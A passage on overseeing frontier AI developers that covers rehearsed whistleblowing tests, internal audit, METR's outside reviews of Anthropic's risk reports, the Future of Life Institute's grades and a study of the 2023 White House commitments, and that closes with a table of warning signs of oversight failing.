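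An institution can test its reporting channel with rehearsed reports. For example, a volunteer might call the safety office on a Friday evening to say that a model upload has begun by mistake. The organizer would record when someone answers, when a person who can block the upload hears about it, and whether the caller's supervisor learns who called. In a second test, a volunteer could object to a release the board has approved, because staff who handle accident reports well may not know how to handle a disagreement.

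A rehearsed report must not accuse a real person, and the organizer should end the exercise before anyone alerts another organization. Frequent tests could lead staff to dismiss a real alarm as a drill, so they need a rule to treat every report as real until the organizer says otherwise.

### Internal audit

Whoever runs these checks must not report to the people they examine. Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that AI companies should give this job to a permanent internal audit unit. It could find risk controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone noticing, so directors who hear only from the developers may not know what they are approving.

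An auditor might pick 20 past releases at random and compare the date of each approval with the date the model went online. The auditor would also check whether the team had met the board's conditions. Comparing the dates would have exposed Microsoft's 2022 test of GPT-4 in India, which went ahead without the safety board's approval, but only after the test had begun. To review an incident, the auditor would start with the first message in which anyone mentioned the problem and trace what happened from there to the correction.

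Schuett acknowledges that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognize a bad practice. The last problem is especially serious in AI, because an auditor can confirm that a team ran every required test without knowing that the tests were too easy. The audit unit therefore needs at least one person who could have designed the tests. That person will probably have come from the teams under audit and may want to return to them.

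Many universities already have an internal audit office that checks how departments spend money. That office could also check AI approvals if it borrowed a technical expert. An institute with thirty staff cannot keep a separate unit, so it would do better to exchange auditors with another institute.

### What an outside auditor adds

An outside auditor can publish a disagreement, which an employee usually cannot. Outsiders can also apply one method to several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside companies.

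METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show the value and limits of such reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since, and it found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of model use and counted a missing answer as a "no". Colleagues who shared the conclusion could easily have missed these flaws, and might then have used the same weak method on a more capable model.

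In November the two sides disagreed about more than method. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

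In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

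The numbers don't show which side was right. Most of METR's team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but factors of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Still, a company that thinks it may have crossed its threshold should say so publicly, because the warning is meant to come early. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based on expected progress, but the timing alone does not show that METR changed its mind.

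METR had unusual access to Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. It saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers, though it did not ask to try the models itself. Readers saw much less, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

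Anthropic's reason for removing the material is serious, since a recipe for faster AI research could make the AI race more dangerous. But the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and every outside auditor should insist on this right. A company could also show the full text to a second reviewer, bound by the same secrecy, who would say publicly whether the evidence supports the first reviewer's conclusions.

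Other reviews that year were more limited:

- In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.
- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

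Companies might describe any of these as an independent review, so readers should check what the reviewers could examine, who could change what they wrote, and who paid them. Experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute thought that money from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited the independence of the companies' outside testers. They also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The six companies in the White House accord have to hire an outside auditor or evaluator by December 31, but the terms of those contracts will matter more than the deadline.

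An outside review also requires someone with authority to want it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of that document but had not done so. Reviews on a fixed schedule would not depend on people who may prefer not to request them.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Most outsiders have to judge a company by what it publishes. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

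Three of the four indicators for governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: whether a company's policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Alibaba Cloud got a D- in this area, and xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The experts gave companies some credit for anonymous channels and for covering AI-specific concerns. But even the highest-scoring companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and on checking the quality of the system. This is consistent with OpenAI's policy, which contains no commitment to measure how well its channel works. The experts also judged that several companies had not followed their policies. For example, they marked Meta down for enforcing a nondisparagement agreement.

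The institute lists several weaknesses in its method. It cannot verify what companies tell it, and often cannot distinguish a company with bad practices from one that publishes little. The experts disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where nobody had reported any retaliation. The lack of reports could mean that the companies treat staff well, or that no one dares to complain.

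Small differences between grades mean little. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. A change from one edition to the next may also only reflect different weights. The institute gives two overall grades for OpenAI, a C in its table and a C+ in the text. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so whether its grade fell depends on which is correct. The index is more useful for finding what companies lack altogether, such as a published policy, than for ranking companies with similar grades.

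### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents showed that it had met it by the end of 2024. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest.

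The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, while Apple scored 13. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. The average for this commitment is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 percent in its results section, but only 17 matches the individual company scores it describes.

Wang and colleagues used one indicator to check whether the companies had kept their promise to empower their trust and safety teams. To meet it, a company needed a named team with enough resources or with authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met this standard. Google's result seems at odds with the Future of Life Institute's later complaint that nobody could tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a launch, though a team can take part in every launch review without having the power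 to block a launch.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some scores are also inflated. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such products got the points automatically. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company may have met an indicator by doing something it would have done anyway.

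Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also suggest that companies publish a report after six months on what they did about each commitment. For the White House accord, those reports would be due at the end of March 2027. Without them, researchers checking the accord will again have to search company websites and guess at what the websites leave out.

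### Signs of failure

Most of the warning signs below can have more than one cause, so an institution should identify the cause before it pays for a remedy.

| Sign | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report few hazards, but auditors find many | People don't recognize hazards, or they fear the consequences of reporting | Ask a random sample of staff which it is, then improve the training or move the channel away from their managers |
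| Staff cannot name the channel | They saw it once in an online module | Rehearse a report every year with the real phone number |
| Reports arrive quickly, but the work continues | The person on call cannot stop it or doesn't understand the report | Let that person pause work, and name an expert to call |
| The board changes nothing | Members have too little time or knowledge, or don't want to upset colleagues | Plant a test proposal, pay for reviewing time and add an outside specialist |
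| The board demands many small changes | Members want to look careful | Require them to name the harm that each change prevents |
| Projects reach the board after the model is online | Researchers can upload without approval | Block uploads that have no review number |
| Hazards turn up months late | Staff check only a sample of records, or every check relies on the same evidence | Have outsiders search old records and run their own tests |
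| The same kind of incident happens again | The correction was only a reminder | Test every correction before closing the case |
| Executives never reject the reviewers' advice | They trust the reviewers, or the reviewers have stopped objecting | Have auditors compare draft recommendations with final ones |
| People who raise concerns soon leave | Retaliation, or frustration at getting no answer | Have someone outside management interview them and review any dismissals |
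| The public report is more confident than the internal one | Managers want to reassure customers or investors | Let an outside auditor read both and publish any important difference |
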